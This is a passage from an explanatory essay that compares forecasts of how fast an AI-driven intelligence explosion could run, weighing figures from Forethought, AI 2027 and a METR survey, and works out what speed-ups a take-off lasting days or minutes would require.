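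The AI Futures Project requires a lead only twice that size for superintelligence, but across virtually all cognitive tasks. If Greenblatt is right, and if the gains carried over from AI research to everything else, six years of progress would be enough to reach it. Forethought gives a 60% chance of three years' progress within one year and a 20% chance of ten years' progress, so its chance of six years' progress must lie between 20% and 60%, a range that includes Lifland's 30%.

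The word "year" can also mislead, because forecasts define it differently. AI 2027 has 114 years of human work between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, whereas Forethought allows at most 16 years of progress before software reaches its limits. These figures don't contradict each other, since each successive year of human work might achieve less, while each of Forethought's years is a fixed amount of progress, equal to a tenfold rise in effective compute.

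Forecasters would still disagree if they all used the same milestones. Progress accelerates, at least at first, in about 60% of Forethought's runs, but better research taste produces acceleration in only 38% of the AI Futures Model's runs. Erdil and Barnett expect an explosion to end after a small fraction of the progress that Forethought expects. Nobody can settle these differences without better data on the returns to research.

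The forecasters also disagree about whether success in AI research would carry over to other work. Lifland and colleagues treat top-expert-dominating AI as the next milestone in the same progression. Tadepalli finds it plausible that AI would get stuck on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Getting stuck there would have little effect on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives, but it could add years to a take-off that ends in superintelligence.

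METR's survey found a still deeper split over consequences. The experts' median estimate of the chance of each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in one year, was over 18%, while the superforecasters put each below 0.5%. The gap remained even when the two groups assumed that AI progress would become three or ten times as fast. Most of the experts thought a tripled pace would imply AGI. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes anyway.

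### What days or minutes would require

In 2013 Yudkowsky still allowed for "months or years, or days or seconds". None of the current models gives days or minutes as the typical length of a whole take-off.

Even with its most favourable inputs, Forethought's simulation is far from such lengths. With a 32-fold initial speed-up, the first doubling of software takes just under three days. If r is 3.6, each doubling takes 14% less time than the last, on Forethought's central assumption about how much researchers get in one another's way. Three years of progress, or 24 of these doublings, takes about three weeks.

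To fit the same progress into a shorter time with feedback that strong, the initial speed-up would have to be much larger.

| Time for three years of progress | Initial speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Three weeks | About 30 times |
| One day | About 640 times |
| One hour | About 15,000 times |
| One minute | About 900,000 times |

AI 2027's inputs can produce a time of days only for the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. At the low end of the project's range, this step would take people 2.4 years, so AI that made research at least 250 times as fast would finish it in three and a half days or less. The step before it, from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, would still take about two weeks, even at the low end of its range. The median estimate for the last step is 95 years of human work, which would take 17 days if AI research ran at 2,000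 times the human pace throughout. Finishing that work in a day would require research to run about 35,000 times as fast as the human pace, and finishing it in a minute about 50 million times as fast.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even with stronger feedback, growth can't become vertical unless the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. Anyone who forecasts a take-off of minutes therefore needs a reason to expect rounds lasting seconds.

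Forethought leaves open the possibility that superhuman AI would discover a radically different way to make progress, one that didn't depend on large gains in effective compute. Its simulation doesn't include such a discovery, so Davidson and Houlden accept that they may underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. But a person or an AI would first have to make the discovery. Even AI researchers thinking 120 times as fast as people, the speed they might reach after six years' worth of progress, would do only two hours' worth of thinking in a minute.
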